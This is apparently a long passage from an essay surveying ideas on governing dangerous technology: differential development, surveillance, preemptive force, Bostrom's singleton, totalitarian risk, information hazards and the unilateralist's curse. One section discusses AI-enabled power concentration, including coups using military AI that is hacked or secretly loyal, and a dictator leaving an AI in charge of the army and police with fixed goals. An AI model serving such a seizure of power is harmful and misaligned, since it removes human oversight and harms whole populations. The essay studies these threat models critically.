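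Bostrom warned that once many parties have a technology, it becomes extremely hard to keep it from others. But technologies can spread slowly. Nielsen points to ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States pressed ASML in 2018 to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen thinks copying its machines could take well over a decade. A delay that long would be enough to close every gap in the table except the last.

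### Responsible countries and the 2003 FAQ

Many technologies help attackers and defenders equally. Bostrom considered these neutral for security unless countries "we identify as responsible" develop them, in which case he saw them as an advantage because they increase "our technological superiority over our potential enemies". This is the weakest part of the section, because the potential enemies presumably consider themselves responsible too, and if they follow the same advice, the result is the kind of arms race that Bostrom feared.

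In the 2003 version of the *Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom's answer on whether to ban dangerous technologies repeats the advice with a qualification. He recommended that responsible countries speed up the development of technologies with decisive military uses "unless they can be verifiably banned". He added that the ability to verify and enforce a ban may change as the international system or surveillance technology develops. Max More had all but ruled out a worldwide ban, whereas Bostrom based his doubts on current conditions, so better enforcement would weaken his case against bans.

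The FAQ is less convincing on artificial intelligence. Bostrom wrote that a serious risk would emerge only when machines approached or surpassed human abilities, and that "at that point" one should promote friendly systems and prevent unfriendly ones. This fits badly with his own principle, because protective work that begins only when the danger does has no head start.

### The case for surveillance

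Bostrom thought some technologies were especially worth promoting because they reduce many risks at once. Apart from superintelligence, he named information technology, methods of increasing human intelligence, and surveillance. He saw a strong case, at least at first sight, for pursuing them "as vigorously as possible". Surveillance would make necessary regulation easier to enforce. More surveillance would also make more bans workable, since its limits were one of his reasons for thinking that bans leak.

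Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote that dictators could use surveillance, just as people can use hammers to crush skulls. His safeguard was the two-way transparency that David Brin had proposed in *The Transparent Society* (1998), under which citizens can watch the agencies that watch them. On balance, Bostrom still thought the technology was well worth promoting.

Two-way transparency, which the paper mentions in a footnote, would not be much protection against the surveillance-backed world government that the paper ranks among the existential risks. It would help people notice such a government forming, but they would still need courts, elections or an army to stop it. It would also be hard to practise in the cases that matter most, since inspectors who find the design of a doomsday weapon can't safely show it to everyone. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. He has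 suggested that a provably beneficial form might be possible, but he calls this speculative.

### Force against states that refuse

Bostrom recommended strict control of a technology, backed by war if necessary, in one hypothetical situation. A leading laboratory has just built a general-purpose assembler. Dangerous replicators will clearly be much easier to make than a reliable immune system, and designs for the replicators may already be on the internet. Most of the research behind the assembler is public, so other laboratories will soon have their own. The technology will then reach rogue states and hate groups, and eventually perhaps lone psychopaths, until someone releases a nanobot that destroys the biosphere.

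Bostrom wrote that the only option would be to keep assemblers from spreading until defences were in place. Governments would have to limit the uses of assemblers temporarily and monitor compliance thoroughly, but they would not have to ban them. They would first press any state that refused to join, and if persuasion failed, they would have to use or threaten force. In the gap model, the coalition would hold the monthly risk close to zero while researchers finished the defence.

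Bostrom did not think the world could rely on ordinary diplomacy. If most countries banned a destructive form of nanotechnology but a few less scrupulous ones kept developing it, the bans would achieve little. Paying those countries to sign a treaty might also fail, because each would have a reason to hold out for more, even though all would be better off if everyone signed.

Bostrom argued that preventing the destruction of humankind overrides the usual prohibition on violating a state's sovereignty. In his view, a state that goes ahead without adequate regulation commits an act of aggression even if it has attacked no one, because it endangers the world more than it would by firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He therefore considered a strike against it a kind of self-defence. The strike should only reduce the threat to an acceptable level, and it might be appropriate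 to compensate the country's people, most of whom would bear little or no blame. He wanted the public to consider the case in advance because democracies find it difficult to act before they have seen what is at stake, and the first demonstration of this danger might destroy humankind.

If all of Bostrom's suppositions are true, it is hard to reject his conclusion without valuing sovereignty above human survival, but it is also hard to know that they are true. In his example, nobody doubts that the assembler works, that the defence is far off, or that the technology will spread from the state that refuses to join. Real governments would have to act on disputed intelligence about secret programmes. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have.

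A policy of preemption would also give any government that expected an attack good reason to hide its work or acquire weapons that could deter the attackers. It would strengthen the incentive to strike first, which Bostrom already feared from nanotechnology. If the targeted state had nuclear weapons, a strike might start a nuclear war.

Force is also badly suited to nanotechnology, which would need no conspicuous factories. An army can compel a government to sign a treaty, but it can't bomb a laboratory that nobody has found. Control would therefore depend mostly on the monitoring programme, and Bostrom did not explain how monitoring could succeed where a ban would leak. His best reply is that the controls have to last only until the defence is ready. But he listed as an open question how long nanotechnology could be kept strictly regulated.

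The coalition would also control the most powerful manufacturing technology ever built and the means to watch everyone else, and it would decide when the emergency was over. Bostrom proposed no check on this power. Elsewhere in the paper, he recommended that states gradually stop seeking security through unilateral strength and build an integrated international security system, but he left the choice of policies open.

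### Telling protection from danger

To put technologies in a safer order, someone has to know in advance which ones are dangerous. People have sometimes failed badly at this. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. As Sandberg recounts, the authorities told him the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber.

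Sandberg thinks prediction is sometimes possible. Solar power is fairly obviously beneficial overall, and a new long-lived poison is fairly obviously not. He thinks the judgement is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than conventional ones long before anyone built them, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. The judgement is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects.

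Nielsen is more worried, because he keeps meeting well-informed people who disagree about whether a technology is defensive or offensive, each sure that the answer is obvious. A working missile shield may make a country readier to strike first, even though it sounds defensive, because the country has less to fear from retaliation. Vaccines can help an attacker who immunizes his own side before spreading a disease, though Nielsen thinks they are clearly protective on balance. He also suspects that few people today would share Bostrom's 2002 view that work on superintelligence makes the world safer. Nielsen wonders whether the category is defined well enough to be useful, and recommends that independent evaluators regularly reassess each line of work.

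*Beyond defensive technology* raises the different problem that defensive technologies mostly protect the existing state of affairs, good or bad. Techniques that make an AI system resist manipulation are good for safety, but they would also help a dictator who uses such systems to monitor his subjects, since the subjects could no longer trick the software. This matters for Bostrom's principle because he counted a permanent tyranny as an existential disaster, and a technology that defends against attack can also protect a tyranny from revolution.

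### Safer substitutes and defensive acceleration

The principle had its first full academic treatment twenty years after Bostrom stated it. Working mainly at Oxford, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, presented it as a way for governments, companies and charities to manage a whole portfolio of technologies. Sandberg was one of the authors. They credited the concept to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* of 2014, although he had defined it in 2002. In a summary, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, they set three kinds of protective technology against those that increase risk:

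- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Sandberg gives the example of the coded locks that guard nuclear weapons against unauthorized use.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the risky technology, as vaccines do.
- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does for fossil fuels.

Substitutes are the most valuable addition because they address Bostrom's reason for expecting bans to fail. If people break a ban because they want what the technology provides, a safer way of providing it gives them less reason to cheat. The ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, Bostrom's example of one that could tolerate some leaks, worked partly because manufacturers found replacements. A substitute can also become cheaper as people adopt it. According to Sandberg, the price of a solar module falls by about 20 per cent with every doubling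 of the total number shipped, so after ten doublings it costs roughly a ninth of what it did. Substitutes don't deter someone who wants a weapon in order to kill people.

Speeding up protection is also politically easier, because any one funder can start a protective project without persuading the rest, whereas slowing a dangerous technology takes nearly everyone's cooperation. Sandberg's clearest example is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Governments and companies foresaw that quantum computers would be able to break almost all of today's codes, and they began work on the replacement before attackers had such a computer.

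In 2022, Sandbrink and colleagues proposed a "principle" of responsible innovation. In their December 2023 revision, they more modestly described the approach as one lens that can suggest options, and said that it does not replace broader governance. The later position seems right, given how often people disagree about which technologies are protective.

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, brought the idea to a much larger audience with an essay in 2023 and a sequel, *d/acc (2025)*. The abbreviation stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Like Bostrom, Buterin wants to develop defences ahead of weapons, but unlike the Bostrom of 2002, he insists that the defences should not give central authorities more power. He imagines cheap air filters, pocket virus detectors and openly published vaccine recipes stopping a pandemic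 in 2042 within two months, without anyone having to be in charge. He rejects the constant surveillance that Bostrom would describe in 2019 because he thinks central authorities are often the source of the danger.

Buterin opposes a general slowdown because it would delay enormous benefits and, outside a totalitarian world, whoever cheats most gets ahead. He grants that slowing can work for a while, citing nuclear non-proliferation. But he found one criticism of his 2023 essay compelling. If superintelligence is only a few years away, there is no time to build all these defences, so someone must also "slow down the bad", and he had offered no specific plan for that.

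In the sequel Buterin discussed two measures. The milder is legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI systems, and perhaps for owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If that proved too weak, he would favour the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. For example, industrial AI chips could require weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. This is close to Bostrom's temporary limits on assemblers. Buterin, too, ended up wanting an emergency measure that depends on central institutions, though he would split control among several of them and leave consumer hardware alone.

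### Recent assessments

Much recent work on AI policy expresses doubt that defence can win by speed alone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* is pessimistic because the defences would have to work in every relevant field, against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. If there were five such fields and defence had an independent 90 per cent chance of success in each, it would succeed in all five only 59 per cent of the time. *Superintelligence Strategy (2025)* adds that attackers often have the advantage. An engineered germ spreads by itself while researchers are still looking for a cure, and someone attacking a power grid needs only one weakness that its defenders have missed. The paper recommends spreading dual-use technologies widely where they favour defence and withholding those that give attackers a catastrophic advantage.

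The same tool often serves both attackers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* warns that work on defensive AI may also speed up attacks, since software that finds weaknesses for a company to repair can also find them for a criminal. Changing the order of inventions can't help when both sides use the same invention, but people can still change who gets it first. *Asymmetry by Design (2025)* proposes "differential access" for AI tools in cybersecurity, with policies that range from encouraging use to denying access by default, so that defenders benefit before attackers do. This head start is useful only if defenders repair their systems before it runs out.

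Successful defence can also create new dangers. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* imagines a country that builds impenetrable walls along its borders to keep out one neighbour. Another neighbour secretly holds contagious biological weapons but has never used them, for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls remove that fear. The essay concludes that no technology favours defence everywhere, because the effect depends on who is in conflict and what they want. It still supports careful defensive work, but puts more weight on alliances and political institutions than Buterin does.

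Automating AI research could make the timing harder to control. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation (2026)*, it could determine whether offensive capabilities arrive before the safeguards against them, since it can speed up both. If it speeds up capabilities more, safeguards will fall further behind. Rapid progress could also push governments into hasty decisions, including restrictions on AI development that are too broad or unenforceable.

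## The singleton: one decision-maker at the highest level (2002–2006)

The coalition that Bostrom imagined controlling assemblers would have needed authority over every state on Earth. In 2002 he already called an arrangement with that much authority a singleton, but he introduced the idea to deal with evolution rather than weapons. He was worried about the whimper scenario in which competition among digital minds gradually eliminates whatever makes life worth living.

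### The evolutionary argument

Bostrom outlined the worry in an appendix to the 2002 paper. It has eleven steps, which he offered as a suggestive story and not as a proof. Condensed to six, they run as follows:

1. Evolution turned simple replicators into human beings, but this is a single case, and nobody would be here to notice if it had gone otherwise. It is poor evidence that evolution tends to produce things we value.
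2. Human evolution is slow because each generation takes at least fifteen years or so, a limit that digital minds would not have.
3. The activities that pay best in their world may not be ones we value, so anyone who keeps up unproductive hobbies will fall behind.
4. If property rights were almost perfectly secure, the hobbyists would survive but own a shrinking share of everything. Otherwise they would probably die out.
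5. A society could protect its hobbyists, for example by taxing everyone else, but it would then lose ground to societies that did not.
6. The only remedy may therefore be a world with just one independent agent at the highest level.

The fuller version is *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which Bostrom had circulated in draft in May 2001. He described two ways in which competition could go wrong. In the first, uploads start buying in skills from specialists, beginning with arithmetic, then language, and eventually even their own decision-making. Keeping a whole mind becomes like growing your own vegetables, and those who do it lose out to cheaper competitors. The economy could end up full of brilliant modules, with no conscious being to enjoy the wealth. In the second, the workers stay conscious but do only drab, repetitive work. Bostrom wanted only to show that we have no good reason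 to be confident that neither will happen.

Bostrom doubted that usefulness as a signal would save play such as dancing and poetry. Biologists explain much extravagant behaviour as a signal that is hard to fake, just as only a fit peacock can grow a huge tail. But many such displays serve to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. Uploads could also hire auditors to inspect each other's abilities directly. And a signal that is hard to fake need not be worth having, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth.

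Bostrom thought that trying to prevent purely competitive minds from arising would not work either. Some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to get ahead, and stopping new variants might require a static society that banned experiments. He preferred to change the incentives by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds that still enjoy things. He did not expect a free market to protect such minds on its own, because productive agents might rob the others, values might drift over time, and people who wanted conscious life to continue would each leave someone else to pay for it.

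A made-up example shows why a single country could not do it alone. Suppose two powers start out equally rich. One grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other spends more on art and leisure and grows by 2 per cent. After a century the slower-growing power has 27 per cent of their combined wealth, and after five centuries less than 1 per cent. By then it is still about 20,000 times richer than when it began, so its shrinking share is a disaster only if the rival seizes its wealth or does something regrettable with the rest. Bostrom did regret how purely competitive agents would use their wealth, and compared them to a fire that consumes resources others could have put to better use.

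Bostrom concluded that *only* a singleton could control evolution, but he counted even a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton. If several countries agreed on a lasting tax and enforced it everywhere, he would say that they had formed one.

### Definition and forms

Bostrom devoted a short note to the idea, *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which a journal published in 2006. It defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

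A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. Bostrom suggested that such a machine might enforce a few background conditions, like basic security, so discreetly that people would hardly notice it in daily life.

He also described two forms that need no government. All sufficiently advanced cultures might come to share the same basic values. Or a moral code might spread under which followers favour one another. Once enough people followed it and could check on each other, everyone else would gain by joining, so the code would be self-enforcing. Calling shared values an "agency" is a stretch, and Bostrom said he was using the word broadly. People with identical values can still disagree about the facts, so they won't necessarily act together.

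### Why it matters for dangerous technology

According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. Two states may both prefer a world without nanotechnological weapons but build them anyway because neither can trust the other to abstain. A singleton has no rival to fear and can stop its own regions from racing each other. It would also remove a problem Bostrom had raised in 2002, that a few states can refuse to sign a treaty or hold out for better terms.

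A lone terrorist is a harder case, because controlling taxes and borders does not reveal a hidden laboratory. But a singleton must by definition be able to prevent *any* threat to its existence, including a nanobot that eats the biosphere. On a strict reading, a world republic that missed the laboratory because it respected privacy would not be a singleton. Even a democratic singleton would therefore have to surveil people. In 2019 Bostrom treated policing individuals and global governance as separate requirements, which is clearer.

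Bostrom listed three more problems that a singleton could solve. It could prevent the evolutionary outcomes he feared. It could prevent a race to colonize space in which, according to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, competitors would burn up the resources they were racing for. It could also keep one state or small group from using a decisive technological advantage to harm everyone else or take most of the world's wealth. That last benefit depends on timing, because a group with such an advantage might form a singleton itself. Bostrom argued that a singleton created beforehand could share the gains more fairly.

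The main disadvantage of a singleton is that it might be bad. States go bad too, but other states limit the damage. They can overtake a country with a ruinous economic system, invade it, take in its emigrants, pass on their inventions, or show its people that life could be better. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to do any of this. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within its borders. This is weak protection, because a singleton that turned bad could abolish the variety. He also mentioned the extra layer of bureaucracy, and the risk of war if one country tried to unite the world by force.

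A singleton could keep a ban on a technology in place indefinitely, but if it banned the wrong thing, no other country could continue the work and prove it wrong. This is how the misguided world government that Bostrom described in 2002 could cause a crunch. He was therefore cautious about recommending a singleton. He ended the 2004 paper by saying that even if a singleton were the only way to prevent an eventual catastrophe, what to promote now would be a separate question, since creating one might also make a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime more likely.

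### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom also asked whether intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He called the claim that it will the "singleton hypothesis" and thought it more likely true than not, though he considered the question open.

His first piece of evidence was that people have organized themselves in ever larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now regional alliances and international institutions. If this trend continues, it ends in a singleton.

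The 2004 paper contains a good reply to this. Bostrom opens it by warning that past progress may have been luck, and that even a robust trend may not continue. He was writing about evolution, but the warning applies equally to politics, and he doesn't repeat it when he extrapolates political integration in the same paper. The trend is also uneven. The United Nations had 51 members when it was founded and has 193 today, mostly because empires broke up. The last step may also be unlike the earlier ones, because fear of outsiders has often helped to hold tribes and nations together, and a world state would have no outsiders.

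Bostrom acknowledged that the technological evidence is mixed. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, communications and artificial intelligence could all make a singleton easier to form. Cryptography could make it harder, at least for types that rely on strong central control. He put some weight on the possibility that whoever gained a large, sudden lead in artificial intelligence or nanotechnology could use it to stop everyone else from catching up. He also thought that a catastrophe could build support for unification, noting that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. But these examples also weaken his case, since neither body came close to being a singleton even after tens of millions of deaths.

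Bostrom supplied the premise for a better argument for the hypothesis, but did not spell it out. He thought that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable, because surveillance and mind control could prevent any internal challenge. A divided world has no such permanence. Suppose that each century brings a 2 per cent chance that a permanent singleton forms. The chance that one has formed after *n* centuries is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which passes 50 per cent after 35 centuries and keeps rising. The argument fails if singletons tend to collapse, if humanity dies out first, or if settlers spread through space beyond anyone's control. It supports only the claim that a singleton will form eventually, and gives no reason to expect one soon or to expect a good one.

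### Caplan on world totalitarianism

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the worst form of singleton in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a volume that Bostrom and Ćirković edited. He began by noting that the main totalitarian regimes did not last. Hitler's was defeated in war within thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. In excerpts he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan asked whether totalitarianism inherently fails to last or whether this was just good luck.

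Caplan concluded that whether a totalitarian regime lasts depends largely on succession, because each new generation of leaders has to believe in it. As long as freer countries exist, the regime must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, and what those leaders learn demoralizes them. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could shut out such influences altogether. Caplan therefore saw great danger in any technology that helps with succession and in any movement towards world government. On The Volokh Conspiracy, the legal scholar Ilya Somin recommends Caplan's chapter and adds that rivals can also overthrow a totalitarian state. Writing for the Cato Institute, he pointed out that nobody could escape a world government by moving abroad.

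Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admitted that this involved guesswork. On Econlib (2008), he quoted his warning that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the rationale for world government, so that "unification itself is the greater threat". He added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

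The 5 per cent figure doesn't show whether unification is the greater threat, because it combines the chance that the world unites with the chance that a united world turns totalitarian. If the chance of unification is 20 per cent, a united world has a 25 per cent chance of turning totalitarian, which equals the lowest figure Bostrom was willing to give for existential disaster of every kind. On those numbers, and if a lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction, a world government would have to remove nearly every other risk just to keep the total risk from rising. If unification is as likely as Bostrom thought, the same 5 per cent implies that a united world has at most a 10 per cent chance of turning totalitarian, and the case for world government is much stronger.

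Caplan's argument applies best to a regime that is totalitarian from the start. A democratic world government would first have to decay, and Herb Kahler, one of Caplan's readers, replied on the same site that a would-be despot would lack the usual excuse of a foreign enemy. The reply has some force, though rulers can also use domestic enemies as an excuse.

In 2024 the career advice organization 80,000 Hours estimated the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1 per cent. This is not clearly more optimistic than Caplan's estimate of 5 per cent over a thousand years, which works out at about 0.5 per cent a century if the risk is constant. 80,000 Hours also counted regimes that dominate only a large part of the world. It reasoned that such a regime would have to emerge, become dominant and then entrench itself, and that no state has come close to doing all three.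 But it thought that artificial intelligence might solve the succession problem, because a dictator could leave an AI system in charge of the army and the police, with error-correcting codes to keep its goals from changing after his death.

### Recent work on lasting concentration of power

Caplan worried about governments that people might create on purpose. Recent work focuses more on small groups that gain control through artificial intelligence, a scenario closer to Bostrom's decisive lead. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (80,000 Hours, 2025) starts from the fact that large undertakings have always needed many willing people, such as the 130,000 employed by the Manhattan Project at its peak. A group that can use AI workers instead no longer has to persuade anyone that its plans are acceptable.

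Hadshar describes three ways this could concentrate power, each making the others easier. A small group could seize a government using military AI systems that it had hacked or that were secretly loyal to it. AI companies could come to pay most of a country's taxes, giving the government less reason to care about its citizens. And people could lose the ability to understand what was happening, because the systems that informed them served the group in charge. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that such a seizure could happen even in an established democracy, and names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to carry it out.

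In an 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar describes a version without a coup. Elections continue and most people grow richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. If they controlled the whole world, this arrangement would be a singleton under Bostrom's definition, even though nobody had voted for it and people might not have noticed it.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the effects could be extremely long-lasting. Though he says he is not confident, he thinks it fairly likely that within our lifetimes people will create institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans in all areas), or that power will become concentrated globally.

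There are good reasons for doubt. Hadshar notes that no country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company as much as 1 per cent, so a group that captured one government would still be far from ruling the world. Most powerful people also have an interest in stopping a rival from taking everything. A lead in AI may not last. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) list the possibility that competitors soon catch up and governments cope with the change. AI could also help a resistance movement organize.

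These doubts make a takeover seem less likely, but if a single company or state could gain control of the world through a technological lead, Caplan's remedy of avoiding world government would not be enough to prevent it. Countries would also have to limit one another's most advanced AI projects and check that everyone complied. Bostrom thought the world might need a singleton to solve coordination problems of this kind.

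## Harm from true information, and why secrets fail (2011–2016)

Every technology begins as knowledge, which is much harder to confiscate than the laboratories and machines that inspectors can look for. Someone who wants to forgo a technology might therefore withhold the discovery behind it, or not make the discovery at all. Bostrom catalogued the ways true information can do harm, and later worked out with Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg why a secret tends to come out even when everyone who holds it means well.

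### How dangerous information travels

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A draft from two years earlier (Bostrom, 2009) has almost the same text, under an epigraph from Ecclesiastes, "he that increaseth knowledge increaseth sorrow". Bostrom aimed only to list the possible harms, not to estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge.

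Bostrom began with six "modes" in which information passes from one person to another. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard can arise without them, since the thought of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be enough to guide a capable developer. A demonstration that the bomb works also shows everyone else that the effort will succeed. After Hiroshima, every government knew that a fission bomb was possible, even if the United States kept the plans secret.

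An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already known. There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker must search for the best one, and defenders who publicly discuss their worst weaknesses do part of that search for him. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom considered rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

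The remaining modes have less to do with technology. In a template hazard, people copy a bad example. In a signaling hazard, an act reveals something about the person who performs it. For example, able academics avoid an important subject because it also attracts cranks. In an evocation hazard, a vivid description causes states of mind that a dry one would not.

Censors usually deal with data hazards by cutting the recipe out of a document, but this leaves the idea in place and may draw attention to it. Bostrom saw the same problem in his own field. He admitted that studying existential risks might do more harm than good, and wrote only that "one likes to believe" otherwise. His 2002 paper was a small attention hazard by this standard, because it ranked the misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely way for humanity to die out.

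### Enemies, databases and development

Bostrom also sorted the hazards by their effects, into six groups:

| Source of the harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Adversaries | Spies obtain the plans of a new weapon |
| Damage to social organization and markets | Genetic tests tell the buyers of health insurance, but not the insurers, who is likely to fall ill |
| Irrationality and error | A good quiz score makes a conceited person more conceited |
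| Damage to valuable states and activities | Someone gives away the result of a recorded football match |
| Information technology systems | A government searches its citizens' e-mail for dissidents |
| Development | Basic research in physics leads to nuclear weapons |

An enemy hazard, from the first group, arises when an enemy or potential enemy becomes stronger by obtaining information. A country's own research can create this hazard if it invents a weapon, the details leak, and its soldiers face that weapon in the next war. Bostrom suggested that the United States might, entirely out of self-interest, refrain from aggressively developing electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, because it depends on electronics more heavily than its adversaries do.

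He then argued that a military leader may gain by advancing more slowly even when a weapon favours nobody in particular. If a country is so far ahead that it faces little serious threat, more research would extend its lead and make it slightly safer for a time. But secrets may leak faster as the gap widens, and perhaps no country can stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its rivals. If so, developing new generations would not extend the lead and would only bring both sides to more destructive wars sooner. A country with far superior conventional weapons might therefore end up worse off by inventing the fission bomb long before its enemies could have done so.

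A technology may also have a final generation. Bostrom suggested that the hydrogen bomb is close to the best possible weapon for deterrence, and once everyone has the best possible weapon, nobody leads. Suppose, for illustration, that ten generations remain and rivals always stay one generation behind by copying the leader. A leader that introduces a new generation every two years runs out after 20 years, while one that takes five years over each keeps its lead for 50. Bostrom concluded that the leader might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead throughout.

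In 2002 he had treated technological superiority over potential enemies as a plain advantage, so this is an important qualification. It also gives a country a reason to hold back that requires no treaty, inspectors or singleton. But the argument supports delay, not permanent abandonment, and it assumes that rivals advance mainly by copying. If they can invent the weapon themselves, a leader that slows down loses its lead. The leader also has to know that it is leading. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, a fear Bostrom considered reasonable at the time, though it proved unfounded.

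Bostrom used the term "information infrastructure misuse hazard" for a system that works as designed but serves a harmful purpose. For example, a trustworthy government might build an enormous database about its citizens. A later and worse government may inherit it, and a government elsewhere may copy it or cite it as an excuse. A twenty-first-century Stalin would find old e-mails and search queries extremely useful, especially those his enemies wrote before he took power, when they had no reason to be careful. This is a better account of the danger than Bostrom gave in 2002, when he dealt with dictators in a footnote and relied on letting citizens watch the authorities, even though citizens can't watch the future officials who will inherit the data.

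A development hazard arises when progress in some field gives people capabilities that lead to harm, regardless of who is currently competing with whom. A discovery is a development hazard if it makes severe accidents likely or if many kinds of people could abuse it, whereas one that is dangerous because it strengthens a particular rival is an enemy hazard. Joy mostly worried about development hazards, since he expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to give almost anyone the means of mass destruction.

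Bostrom's main example was nuclear physics. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which killed perhaps 200,000 people, depended on basic research by physicists, many of whom had entered the profession for the joy of discovery. He thought their naivety was perhaps excusable, although Leo Szilard's example suggested to him that they could have known better by 1933. He was less forgiving of scientists today, who know what happened, and he thought biology might now be where physics was before the Second World War. He also listed nanotechnology, artificial intelligence, and techniques for monitoring and modifying behaviour, which in the worst case could help to establish a permanent and perhaps global totalitarian regime.

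Two of Bostrom's remarks make limited relinquishment look harder than it did in Joy's essay. He noted that dangerous work draws on harmless work. The makers of a biological weapon would use results from medicine, genetics and biochemistry, and economic growth helps to pay for all this research. He also noted that good work can have bad consequences, as when advances that save infants contribute to overpopulation. Stopping a few sinister-looking projects would therefore leave much of the danger in place, and stopping everything that contributes to them would come close to general relinquishment. But Bostrom added that a risky development may still be good on balance and worth pursuing vigorously.

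### Openness, secrecy and investing less

Bostrom catalogued harmful truths but did not argue for censorship. He wrote that in many cases the best response is to do nothing, because ignorance has its own dangers and society may still be investing too little in knowledge. Where the harm comes from partial information, the remedy may be to provide more. Even when some action is necessary, it need not involve bans or secrecy. People can invest less in discovering and spreading certain kinds of information, just as someone who hates spoilers can skip the reviews.

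Investing less is about the mildest form of relinquishment. A funder spends the money on something else, so nobody has to forbid anything or search a laboratory. It is also an easy way to slow a dangerous line of research while a defence catches up, but it affects only the researchers who need that funder.

Bostrom was suspicious of secrecy, which he said had often served special interests. He quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to classified information is the main source of power for many insiders, so they naturally consider publication dangerous. Kantrowitz also thought that a country would become militarily stronger by adopting openness unilaterally, at least in peacetime. Bostrom reported this last view without endorsing it, but he agreed that secrecy encourages corruption and that outsiders often have good reason to doubt insiders who demand it.

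Bostrom nevertheless warned in his last pages that future advances may produce information whose misuse could cause an existential catastrophe. He sketched two opposite responses. One was to abandon the unquestioning pursuit of truth and decide which areas of knowledge to promote, which to leave alone and which perhaps to impede. Scholars tend to favour their own fields, so outsiders would have to take part in these decisions. Bostrom cited Joy as an example and described Joy's proposal as *selective* relinquishment, a fairer description than the 2003 FAQ's "blanket ban".

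Or people could keep supporting free inquiry because it has brought great benefits and any attempt to curtail it is dangerous. They could accept that some truths are harmful and still believe free inquiry is best on balance. They might also hope that two-way transparency, which Bostrom had favoured in 2002, would prevent the worst misuses.

Bostrom did not choose between these. He observed that perhaps the strongest reason for uncompromising openness is itself an information hazard, because the norms of truth-seeking are fragile and convenient exceptions might destroy them. He called it an open question whether more knowledge is safer, and said in a footnote that he hoped to address the policy issues in a companion paper. Anyone who cites the typology as a case for secrecy goes further than he did, although he discussed censorship again in 2019.

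### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several people make a dangerous discovery and each has to decide whether to publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explained in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* why the discovery will probably become public even if none of the discoverers is greedy or malicious. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) had circulated the argument earlier as a working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*.

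In their model, *N* actors can each take some action alone, and each wants to take it only if it would benefit the world. Nobody knows the action's true value, *V*. Each actor's estimate is *V* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and each acts if their own estimate is positive. The action happens if even one of them goes ahead.

Suppose the true value is −1, so the action is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An actor wrongly decides to act only when the error is greater than 1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. Each actor therefore holds back with probability 0.841, and all *N* hold back with probability 0.841ᴺ, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.841ᴺ. The table also gives the result for an action that is twice as harmful.

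| Number of actors | True value −1 | True value −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 90% |

None of these actors is biased. With twenty of them, the average estimate would usually be close to the true value, but the actor with the highest estimate decides what happens, and that estimate tends to be too high. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) begins with a similar problem in auctions, the "winner's curse", in which the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. The model has no matching problem with good actions, because somebody is nearly always willing to take them.

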